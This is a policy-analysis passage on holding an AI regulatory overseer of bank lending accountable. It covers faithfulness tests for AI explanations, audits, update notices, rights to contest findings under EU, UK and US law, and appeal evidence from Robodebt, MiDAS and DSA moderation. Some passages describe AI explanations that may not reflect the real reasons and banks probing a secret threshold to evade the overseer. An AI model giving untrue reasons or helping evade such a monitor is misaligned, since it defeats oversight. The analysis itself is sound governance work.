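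How much this matters depends on how the regulator uses the overseer's explanation. If an official reads a flagged file and finds evidence that the bank refused the applicant because of her age, that evidence supports the enforcement action, and the flag was only a tip. If the official pastes the overseer's explanation into the decision without reading it, the regulator is giving the court reasons that no person acted on and that may not be why the software flagged the file.

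Caputo suggests checking an AI system's explanations against the record and against how the system behaves in similar cases. Suppose the overseer approves a refusal and gives the applicant's irregular income as the reason. A tester can edit the file to make the income steady and run it again. If the overseer still approves the refusal, irregular income was not essential to the verdict. The overseer may have relied on two grounds, either of which was enough, so the tester should remove every ground it stated. If it still approves 400 of 1,000 refusals after such edits, something it did not mention was enough to produce the verdict in 40% of the files.

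But the duty to give reasons and judicial review mostly apply when an agency acts. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A US court would therefore hear a bank that disputed an enforcement action, but probably not an applicant who complained that the overseer had failed to flag the bank's decision to refuse her. The Court left room to review a policy so extreme that the agency has in effect abandoned its duty, but a 20% miss rate is unlikely to qualify. If a legislature wants the regulator to justify its misses, it will probably have to require the regulator to give reasons for its choice of threshold.

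### Caputo and Broughel on whether AI will help

Caputo thinks AI offers a way out of the capability-accountability trap. His argument depends on *scrutability*, meaning how easily outsiders can understand a government decision and tell who is responsible for it. Earlier technology, such as the computer, let agencies do more complicated work, but scarce human experts still had to make sense of it. AI can translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let a court or committee query an enormous record with little effort.

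He would require agencies to keep a *Model and System Dossier* for each important AI system, recording what the system does, how well it performs for different groups, what changed in each version and which official is responsible. Courts would then practise what he calls *deference to audit*. A judge would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the system to a set standard and had an independent body verify this. The judge would not ask whether the agency had a good explanation for an AI-assisted decision, since that might be just a plausible story. If the agency had met the audit requirements, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw.

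Caputo argues that the trap has lasted because the cost of overseeing government has grown at least as fast as the complexity of its work. He expects AI to change this, partly because one audit of a system can cover many of its decisions. But he says he will be proved wrong if the cost of audits rises in proportion to the complexity of the systems, in which case the dossier will be just another layer of paperwork.

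In an essay, Caputo makes a similar case for AI in bureaucracy. Broughel replies that government suffers less from poor information than from poor incentives, which AI does not change. Caputo assumes that the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used. If it is not, AI will help the agency produce better-looking justifications for decisions it would have made anyway.

AI could even make an agency's information worse. Writing a detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take a lot of work, so a good one suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and something useful to say. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated. Broughel compares the problem to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers who cannot recognise a good car will not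 pay extra for one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. If an agency cannot tell informed comments from machine-written ones, it may discount them all, and informed people will stop writing them. Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes.

Caputo concedes that agencies need better incentives and that this will probably take legal reform. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. He thinks it is an open question whether they will.

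This answer is only partly convincing. A parliamentary committee that used AI to read the regulator's reports might find contradictions, but it would not find missed violations that the regulator had never recorded. But Broughel's demand is unusually easy to meet for an AI overseer. The benefits of an air quality rule may take years to appear, whereas an audit office can plant violations and measure a miss rate within a month. Parliament could then judge the regulator by its miss rate and largely ignore its written reports. Deference to audit would give the regulator a reason to cooperate, since a good audit result would make its cases easier to defend. However, if the audit covered only the paperwork, the regulator would have a reason to perfect its paperwork, as Broughel predicts.

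### What US agencies were told to do

In a report for the Administrative Conference, Karanicolas found that agencies were already using AI in enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission used it to look for suspicious filings and insider trading. In a trial, the Environmental Protection Agency used it to choose which sites to inspect, which improved the detection of hazardous waste violations by 47%. These tools are used to monitor firms and traders rather than other AI systems, but they raise similar problems. Karanicolas found that human review was not always meaningful, that agencies lacked clear performance standards, and that risk assessments tended to be done on the assumption that a project would go ahead. He recommended that agencies plan from the start how they would retire a failing system, and thought that a separate oversight body might be justified.

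*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States' own advice, was milder. It recommended that agencies assess the risks of their tools, train the staff who rely on them, list the tools publicly and give people a way to complain. It also recommended that agencies notifying a firm of an enforcement step say whether an algorithm provided "a meaningful basis" for that step. It did not propose a maximum error rate, a plan for retiring tools or a new oversight body. In the lending example, a bank would learn that software had prompted an investigation, but an applicant would not learn that software had cleared the bank's refusal of her application, because the regulator took no enforcement step that called for notice.

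The recommendation built on a 2023 executive order and guidance from the White House budget office. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that April the budget office replaced the guidance with a memorandum telling agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". The memorandum kept some safeguards, including testing before deployment, for "high-impact" systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that this definition excludes a tool that only selects files for staff to read. In their 2025 inventory, agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact. Caputo points out that the government was cutting its expert staff over the same period, which leaves fewer people to check the tools.

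### When an update changes the policy

An agency that amends a rule usually has to announce the change and take comments. Its duties are less clear when the rule stays the same but the software that applies it changes. Caputo proposes requiring notice when an update materially alters the system's results, the factors behind them, its effect on particular groups or its basic design. The agency would update the dossier and explain what it expects to happen. This is less than a full consultation, which would be unworkable for every minor update. In 2015 the Supreme Court barred lower courts from demanding public comment when an agency merely changes its interpretation of a rule. Caputo answers that a large enough change in the software amends the rule itself.

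A regulator can measure such a change by running the old and new versions on the same files. Suppose 100,000 of the month's 1,000,000 loan decisions concern self-employed applicants, and the old version flags 5.075% of decisions in every group. The new version flags 2,000 decisions about the self-employed instead of 5,075, and 48,750 about everyone else instead of 45,675. The total is still 50,750, so comparing only the totals would show no change, even though flags for self-employed applicants fell by more than half. The regulator should therefore have to compare the versions group by group, and to repeat the known-answer tests, because the number of flags does not show how many are right.

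The notice need not reveal everything. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says that agencies may need to disclose less about enforcement tools, to stop firms from gaming them. The regulator could publish the expected effect on each group of applicants and give the technical details privately to the audit office. It should also be allowed to make an urgent fix before giving notice, for example if banks have found a way to hide unlawful refusals.

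The older tools need less adjustment. Budgets and appointments apply as before because they influence the people who run the overseer. Statutory limits can become more exact, because parliament can set a maximum miss rate for the software and an audit office can test whether the software meets it. This would hardly have been possible with several hundred human examiners.

However, automation makes the power to dismiss an agency's head more dangerous. A president or minister who wanted human examiners to go easy on one industry had to get the message to hundreds of people, any of whom might object or tell a journalist, but with an AI overseer, changing one setting is enough. The duty to give notice should therefore cover the regulator's own changes to the threshold and instructions as well as the vendor's updates.

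## Who may contest an automated overseer's finding

Notice of an update lets outsiders question the AI overseer as a whole, but a bank that the overseer has wrongly flagged usually wants just one finding withdrawn. An applicant who was unlawfully refused, and whose refusal the overseer did not flag, would want it flagged. *Contestability* is an affected party's practical ability to challenge a finding and have it reconsidered, and the law gives the bank far more of it than the applicant.

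### Four rights

The *right to be told* covers only the fact that a finding exists and that software produced it. In the lending example, the bank would learn that the overseer had flagged its refusal of a particular applicant, but not why.

The *right to an explanation* also gives the bank the reasons for the finding. The bank might read that the overseer flagged the refusal because the applicant's income comfortably covered the repayments, and notice that the overseer had counted a one-off bonus as salary. But this right doesn't require anyone to correct the mistake.

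Under a *right to human review*, a member of the regulator's staff must review the flag and can withdraw it. The reviewer still works for the body that made the finding, and the review is worth little unless the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority that effective approval requires.

An *appeal* goes to a different body, such as a tribunal, which can change or overturn the finding even if the regulator stands by it.

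A party can have some of these rights without the others. If the bank has a right to review but not to an explanation, it can ask the regulator to look again but can't point to the bonus. If it gets an explanation but can't appeal, it can prove the mistake only to the people who made it. Lawmakers also use "appeal" loosely for a second look by the same agency, so a law that grants an "appeal" may grant only a review.

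### Three challengers

The bank is best placed to contest a finding because it knows its own files, employs lawyers, and hears from the regulator before any penalty.

The applicant knows that the bank refused her, and she can challenge the overseen system by complaining to the bank or suing it. If she wins, she may get her loan, but the overseer's failure to catch the error stays uncorrected unless someone reports the result to the regulator.

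The last challenger acts for the public when no individual can show harm. For example, self-employed applicants as a group lost protection when the update more than halved their flags, but an individual applicant cannot easily show that the old version would have flagged their file. A consumer group or an equality body could challenge the update if it had the figures and the legal standing to use them.

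| | Wrongly flagged bank | Applicant whose unlawful refusal the overseer passed | Consumer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | Yes, once the regulator opens a case | No | Only what the regulator publishes |
| Explanation | The regulator's grounds for acting | The bank's reasons for refusing her, but not the regulator's for passing the refusal | Rarely |
| Human review | Usually, before a penalty | Only if she complains, and not always then | At the regulator's discretion |
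| Appeal | Yes, to a court or tribunal | Against the bank, but seldom against the regulator | Only with standing to sue |

The table describes a typical legal system, and details vary. The bank does better in every row because these rights apply to decisions, and a problem the overseer misses seldom leads to a decision.

Automation weakens the reason for this. A human examiner who never opened an applicant's file made no finding about it, so there was nothing to contest. The AI overseer reads every file and can log a verdict on each, including the 949,250 it passes. A legislature could treat each logged pass as a finding that the applicant may challenge, but none of the laws below clearly does so.

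### Article 22 and the credit-scoring cases

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a contract with them requires it or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation can handle the challenge itself, so this right is closer to review than appeal, though the person can also complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

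The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores and lenders decided on the loans. The National Law Review reported that the court rejected this argument and held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the bank almost always refused the loan when the score was poor, and that having people involved did not change the result.

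The SCHUFA ruling would not help a wrongly flagged bank, because the GDPR protects only human beings. It could help a bank employee if the overseer reported her by name for discriminating against applicants. If a person approved that report, whether Article 22 still applied would depend on how strongly the approver drew on the overseer. Approvers who uphold every flag unread draw strongly on it, but careful approvers in the lending example do not, because they reject about 98% of flags. The employee would need to know the regulator's override rate to tell whether Article 22 applied to her.

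The applicant's position is less clear. The overseer processed her data and nobody else looked at her file, but the bank had refused her, and the overseer's pass did not change her situation. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read SCHUFA as covering steps before the final decision. She could argue that the pass was such a step, because the regulator relied on it entirely when it took no action. The ruling does not settle whether a regulator's inaction is a decision that significantly affects her. Her argument would be stronger if she complained to the regulator and it closed her complaint because the overseer had passed the file.

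SCHUFA and two related cases decided the same day began when members of the public challenged a data protection commissioner's refusal to act against the credit agency SCHUFA, according to the press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023). In the related cases, the court held that national courts must be able to fully review any legally binding decision of a data protection authority, including the rejection of a complaint. This gives people a right to contest a regulator's inaction, which US courts mostly decline to review. But the right applies only to data protection authorities, and only after someone has complained. An applicant who does not know that she was refused unlawfully is unlikely to complain.

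The CJEU's other main ruling concerns explanations. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a customer could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

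The word "actually" makes the requirement hard to meet with a language model, because the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. An organisation that passed on those reasons without testing them could not be sure that it had complied. But the ruling covers only decisions within Article 22, so it does more to help the applicant get an explanation of the bank's refusal than of the overseer's pass.

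### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person approved the decision (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the Act). The affected person can ask the organisation what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not give them a right to have the decision reviewed or to appeal it, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation.

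Article 86 covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope notes, so Article 86 covers the bank's lending model. An overseer that judges whether the bank obeyed the law does not evaluate anyone's creditworthiness and does not obviously fit any other category. The applicant could therefore use Article 86 to ask the bank about its model, but neither she nor the bank could use it to question the regulator about the overseer.

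It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. They left Article 86 unchanged and kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), so the right formally applies already. But the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that no system on the list is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and the list already exists.

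The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use by December 2027 only if its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged lending model without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

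Companies get better protection elsewhere in the Act. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must send a company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company's system breaks the law, and must respect the company's rights of defence. The CJEU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These protections apply whether a person or an AI overseer first noticed the problem, and whether or not a person approved the finding. However, the company cannot see the AI Office's internal documents. If the office used an AI overseer, it could try to classify the overseer's instructions and logs as internal, and the company would then see the accusation but be unable to check how it arose.

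National financial supervisors, rather than the AI Office, oversee most AI systems that banks provide. When they take a measure against such a system, an older EU regulation on market surveillance gives the bank the right to know the exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, to be heard first.

The other challengers have much weaker rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the supervising authority. Consumer groups can do so without showing that they were harmed. But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account". If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a company, the AI Office must reply within four months and give that authority its reasons if it decides not to act. It does not owe those reasons to the person who first complained.

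A public body may be the best route for a public-interest challenge. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can demand documents that the supervisor keeps under the Act when their work requires it. An equality body could use this power to find out whether refusals of self-employed women should be investigated further. It might not get the overseer's own test results, because the Act may not require the supervisor to keep any.

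### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They allow most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result.

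A decision counts as fully automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. In principle, signing a file without reading it is not enough to avoid the safeguards. But the person affected cannot see how long the approver spent on the file, and ministers can make regulations that define what is meaningful. Reed and colleagues note that it is up to regulated firms to prevent rubber-stamping through training and procedures. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it.

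Like the EU rules, these articles protect only human beings. A British bank relies instead on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which provides something close to all four rights. Before the FCA imposes a penalty, it must send the bank a notice with its reasons, consider the bank's response, and generally show the bank the evidence, including material that might undermine the FCA's case. The bank can then take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA. Approval by FCA staff would not remove any of these rights.

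But they begin only when the FCA proposes formal action. If an overseer's flags led the FCA to send a bank more questions or inspect it more often, the bank would have extra work but no decision to appeal.

A British applicant can take her dispute with the bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service. She can also complain about the FCA itself, but only if she suspects that it failed to act properly. She complains first to the FCA and can then go to an independent Complaints Commissioner, who can recommend a remedy but cannot order one.

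### US federal guidance

The US budget office's memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal harmful results, where appropriate. It dropped the 2024 guidance's requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, so people may have a right to review without knowing that such a decision harmed them.

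The memorandum does not require the appeal to go to another body. The 2024 guidance, quoted in the computer scientist Bellovin's *Contestability*, described a "fallback and escalation system", which suggests a more senior official in the same agency. Agencies are expected to follow such guidance, but it generally does not entitle anyone to sue an agency that ignores it.

A regulator can use human approval to avoid its obligations more easily here than in Europe. If its staff sign off every flag, it can argue that its overseer is not high-impact because the real basis for each decision was their own reading of the file. The guidance also refers to affected individuals, so it is of little use to a bank. An applicant whose refusal the overseer passed would have trouble identifying any agency decision to contest.

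The bank has older and firmer rights. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains that US law often requires the government to give people notice and let them present their objections. Companies also have these protections under the constitution's guarantee of due process. A bank can contest an enforcement action before the agency and then in court, but it usually has to wait for a final decision, and a flag is only an early step towards one. The applicant can sue the lender for discrimination, but she can seldom make the regulator explain its inaction.

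### The argument for a right to contest AI

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the US should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement the rules for whole systems, such as testing before use, that American proposals mainly relied on at the time. One argument for it is that people deserve a say in decisions about their own lives, even when those decisions turn out to be right. Another is that it can improve accuracy, because even a system with an excellent overall score can be wrong about an individual, who often has information the system lacks.

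"The Right to Contest AI" sorts contestation procedures along two dimensions. A procedure can set precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline, or a loose standard, such as a "reasonable opportunity" to respond. It can also provide only a process, or add a substantive right that defines when the challenger should win. The second choice matters more for an AI overseer. If the overseer wrongly approves the refusal of an application and the law gives the applicant only a process, the regulator can hear her challenge and then dismiss it because a 20% miss rate is within its tolerance. She needs a rule requiring the regulator to reopen any file where she can show that the refusal was probably unlawful, whatever the overseer's average performance.

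The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) that if consumers cannot see why a system refused them credit, they cannot challenge the refusal, and the companies that use the system escape scrutiny.

An individual right to contest findings does little for the self-employed applicants who lost protection in an update, because none of them can show which verdict changed. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A consumer group could use one to contest the update itself. The group would ask the regulator to compare the two versions and justify the difference, and a tribunal could order the regulator to restore the old version in the meantime. A group right would be most useful against misses, where individual challenges are weakest.

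### Cost, gaming and secrecy

The obvious objection is the cost of staff. Suppose the regulator told every refused applicant that the overseer had passed the refusal and that she could ask for a person to read the file. Suppose also that 300,000 of the decisions the overseer passes each month are refusals, including all 200 misses. If half of the wronged applicants and 2% of the others asked for a review, there would be about 6,100 requests a month. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 3,050 hours, the work of about 25 full-time approvers, and would uncover 100 of the 200 misses.

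That would take a lot of staff time, but about 1.6% of the requests would be justified, the same share as for the overseer's own flags. A random sample of the same size from all the unflagged decisions would contain one or two misses. The comparison depends on wronged applicants being much more likely to complain than others, which may not be true if they can't see signs of discrimination. If only 2% of wronged applicants complained, 6,000 reviews would find about four misses. The regulator could run a trial to check this before committing the staff.

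Banks could also overwhelm the regulator, especially now that AI can draft a challenge to every flag. If the ten approvers upheld every flag they had no time to read, banks would have good grounds to contest about 47,600 flags a month, and rereading those files would take almost 24,000 hours. But most of that work would result from the false alarms and the unread approvals. Lawfare makes the more hopeful point that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors and save money in the long run. Here, a few hundred successful challenges to the same kind of flag should lead the regulator to fix the overseer, if somebody compares the cases.

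Gaming is a more serious problem, because a dishonest bank can use an explanation meant for correcting mistakes to avoid the next flag. Suppose the overseer gives each file a score from 0 to 1,000 and flags those above a secret threshold. If a bank can learn how changes to a file would affect its score and whether the overseer would still flag it, the bank can test a score in the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Ten answers would locate the threshold to within about one point. An applicant with one file and one question learns almost nothing she could exploit. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for an individual would therefore be risky to offer a bank that receives thousands of flags.

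The regulator can limit the risk by explaining findings in terms of the law and the facts. A bank defending itself needs to know which applicant it allegedly treated unlawfully and what evidence supports the charge. It does not usually need the score or the threshold, because the finding should fail if the refusal was lawful, however high the score was. The regulator must be able to prove its case without relying on the overseer's verdict, but it should do that anyway.

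Some challenges do concern the method, for instance if a bank claims that the overseer flags lenders of its type more often than others for the same conduct. Under Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the other party may see. A tribunal could treat the overseer's settings the same way and have an independent expert rerun the overseer on the bank's files in private. The bank would have to trust an expert it could not fully question, but the regulator could no longer defeat a challenge just by declaring its methods secret.

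The need for secrecy is also a weaker reason to keep applicants uninformed than to keep the threshold from banks. Telling an applicant that the overseer reviewed and passed her file does not reveal how to deceive the overseer. She would at least know that a finding existed, and she could contest it if the law allowed it.

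## What appeals correct and what they miss

An appeal corrects only a finding that somebody challenges. Suppose the regulator in the lending example acts on all 49,950 false alarms in a month. If the banks appeal against 2% of these actions and win 80% of the appeals, their 999 appeals correct about 800 errors, or 1.6% of the total. The other 49,150 errors stand.

Appeals are also evidence of how well the overseer works. This evidence is valuable because the banks that bring appeals do not answer to the regulator or the vendor, but it is easy to misread.

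### What a success rate shows

A newspaper that learns banks win 80% of their appeals cannot work out from this what share of the regulator's actions are wrong, because the figure leaves out wronged banks that did not appeal. If the regulator acts on every flag, 98.4% of its actions are wrong, but a far better overseer could produce the same appeal record. Suppose a second overseer also flags 50,750 decisions but gets only 1,000 of them wrong. If the banks appeal against all 1,000 wrong flags and none of the correct ones, and again win 80% of the time, there will be 1,000 appeals and 800 wins, although only 2% of the actions were wrong.

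Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose using successful appeals as a minimum instead of an estimate. They work at Meta and wrote about content moderation, but the reasoning is general. Each successful appeal is an acknowledged error, so there must be at least that many errors, whoever chose to appeal. If *R* is the number of successful appeals, *D* the number of actions and *e* the share of successful appeals that should have failed, the share of actions that were wrong is at least

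(1 − *e*)*R* / *D*.

In the lending example, *R* is 800 and *D* is 50,750, so at least 1.6% of the actions were wrong if every successful appeal deserved to succeed. If the regulator had promised that no more than 1% would be wrong, parliament could tell from these two numbers that the regulator had broken its promise. The regulator could deny this only by arguing that more than about 37% of the successful appeals should have failed. If the promised limit had been 5%, parliament could not detect the breach from the appeals, even though nearly every action was wrong.

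The check requires that the appeals concern the same actions that the regulator counts in *D*, and that whoever decides them applies the original standard to the original evidence. The regulator must also make its promise in advance, without basing it on appeal results. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can defeat the check by granting fewer appeals, so a fall in successful appeals is not by itself an improvement. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tried the method on real records.

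The 200 misses lead to no appeals, because the regulator takes no action that anyone could appeal against. Suppose it raises the threshold, as the banks would like, so that false alarms fall to 2,000 a month and misses rise to 600. At the same rates of appeal and success, there would be 40 appeals and 32 wins, 96% fewer wins than before. A minister who judged the overseer by its appeals would think it had improved, even though the number of wronged applicants it overlooked had tripled.

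### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, shows that appeals can identify a fault early without stopping it. The scheme, which used no AI in the modern sense, compared benefit records with tax records. When the two did not seem to match, it often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including when they earned nothing. The government would then demand that they repay benefits they had been entitled to.

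The government planned to apply the robodebt process to 866,857 instances, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. A minister in a later government told parliament that, from 2016, the tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging income (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

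The government neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", The Canberra Times reported. Appeals would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. By accepting each defeat, the government kept the rulings out of public view, so other people with similar debts could not use them. The Federal Court did not find the scheme unlawful until 2019. By then the scheme had harmed more than 400,000 people, according to a welfare organisation's estimate in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

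The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the department's attention, and another for publishing social security decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Two years after the report, the welfare organisation complained that some had still not been carried out.

One ruling could have settled many Robodebt cases because the same formula produced them. An AI overseer may wrongly flag one loan because it misread a bonus and another because it confused two applicants, so a ruling on the first would do little to settle the second. A regulator could still copy the Australian government's tactic of conceding every appeal that might expose a general fault.

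### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud automatically. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions and imposing large penalties automatically.

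Appeals gave an early sign that Michigan's automated unemployment system was wrongly accusing people of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a state auditor's review in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding affirmed. To learn the error rate among people who had not appealed, the agency had to go back through the cases. An initial review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The agency's full review, finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the fraud accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

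The success rate on appeal was close to the error rate on review, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Many people had no real chance to appeal. In April 2016 the auditor found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Meanwhile the state took money from their wages and tax refunds.

Lawsuits achieved what individual appeals had not. A union and several of the accused settled one case in early 2017, and the settlement was expected to reverse fraud findings against more than 35,000 people, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Compensation took much longer. Other claimants had sued in 2015, in *Bauserman*. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in their favour in summer 2022, and the state agreed that October to pay $20 million, though not everyone it had wrongly accused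 would qualify, Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the period of false accusations.

MiDAS accused people who had lost their jobs and seldom had lawyers. A bank facing an overseer that was wrong 93% of the time would probably complain within weeks, so the MiDAS record overstates how long false alarms against banks would go unnoticed. The rejected applicants in the lending example are more like the people MiDAS accused, and they get even less notice.

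### Appeals against content moderation

The largest body of evidence on appeals against automated decisions comes from social media and other online platforms in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts someone's content or account must explain why and state whether it used automated means, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out. The user can complain to the platform under Article 20 and take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21.

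Much of this moderation is automatic. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok fully automated 91% of its moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. However, the platforms' reporting is unreliable. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for internal complaints since the law took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up half a year of the platforms' own reports. The outside bodies also publish figures. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers the year to March in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The figures for the centre's newest report, which runs to September, come from EconoTimes' *EU Appeals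 Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

| Who decided | Period | Cases | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | About two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after reviewing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 2,900 | 59% |
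| Appeals Centre Europe, after reviewing the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 | 74% |

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Users took only about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, and those disputes may have been unusually strong. Many of the outside bodies' decisions are also defaults, made in the user's favour because the platform did not hand over the content. In the year to March, 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions were defaults. Platforms lost 88% of the centre's cases when defaults are included, but 59% of those in which the centre could examine the content.

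The rise from 59% to 74% does not show that moderation got worse. Scams explain only a little of the rise. They became the largest category of dispute from April, and the centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which a platform had left up a reported scam, but without those cases the rate would still be about 71%. The rest of the rise could come from worse moderation, stronger complaints or other changes in who complained.

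Successful appeals can give a minimum count of moderation errors, but TikTok's figures show how this can go wrong. The company reported that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct, yet it reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about. Both figures can be true because most users do not complain. But TikTok made about 7.1 million reversals, equal to 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative, which is more than the 2.4% error rate it acknowledged. The figures may still be consistent, since some of the complaints probably concerned earlier removals, suspended accounts or content that TikTok had left up. The EU's public database also contains only 169 million of these actions. Outsiders cannot match complaints to decisions, so the minimum is weak evidence here.

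### Who appeals

In the year to March, 44% of eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe were about restoring an account and 16% were about restoring content. In another 39%, the person or organisation wanted the platform to remove something it had left up. The DSA lets people who report content contest a decision not to remove it, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains in a discussion of advertising.

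These disputes are appeals against misses. The centre reviewed the content in more than 2,100 of them and disagreed with the platform in 63%. More than 1,000 came from three organisations that monitor hate speech, and platforms lost 68% of those. One of the three, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its cases, which were mostly about posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed. Organised groups can therefore expose misses that the victims might never have contested.

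They can do so because posts are visible to anyone who looks. A consumer group in the lending example cannot see the banks' refusals or the overseer's verdicts on them. Even with a legal right to contest a miss, the group could do little without access to the files.

Winning an appeal does not always help, because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had carried out its decisions for the three organisations. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that TikTok handled content as another body, User Rights, recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%. Some of these writers work for User Rights and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's growth.

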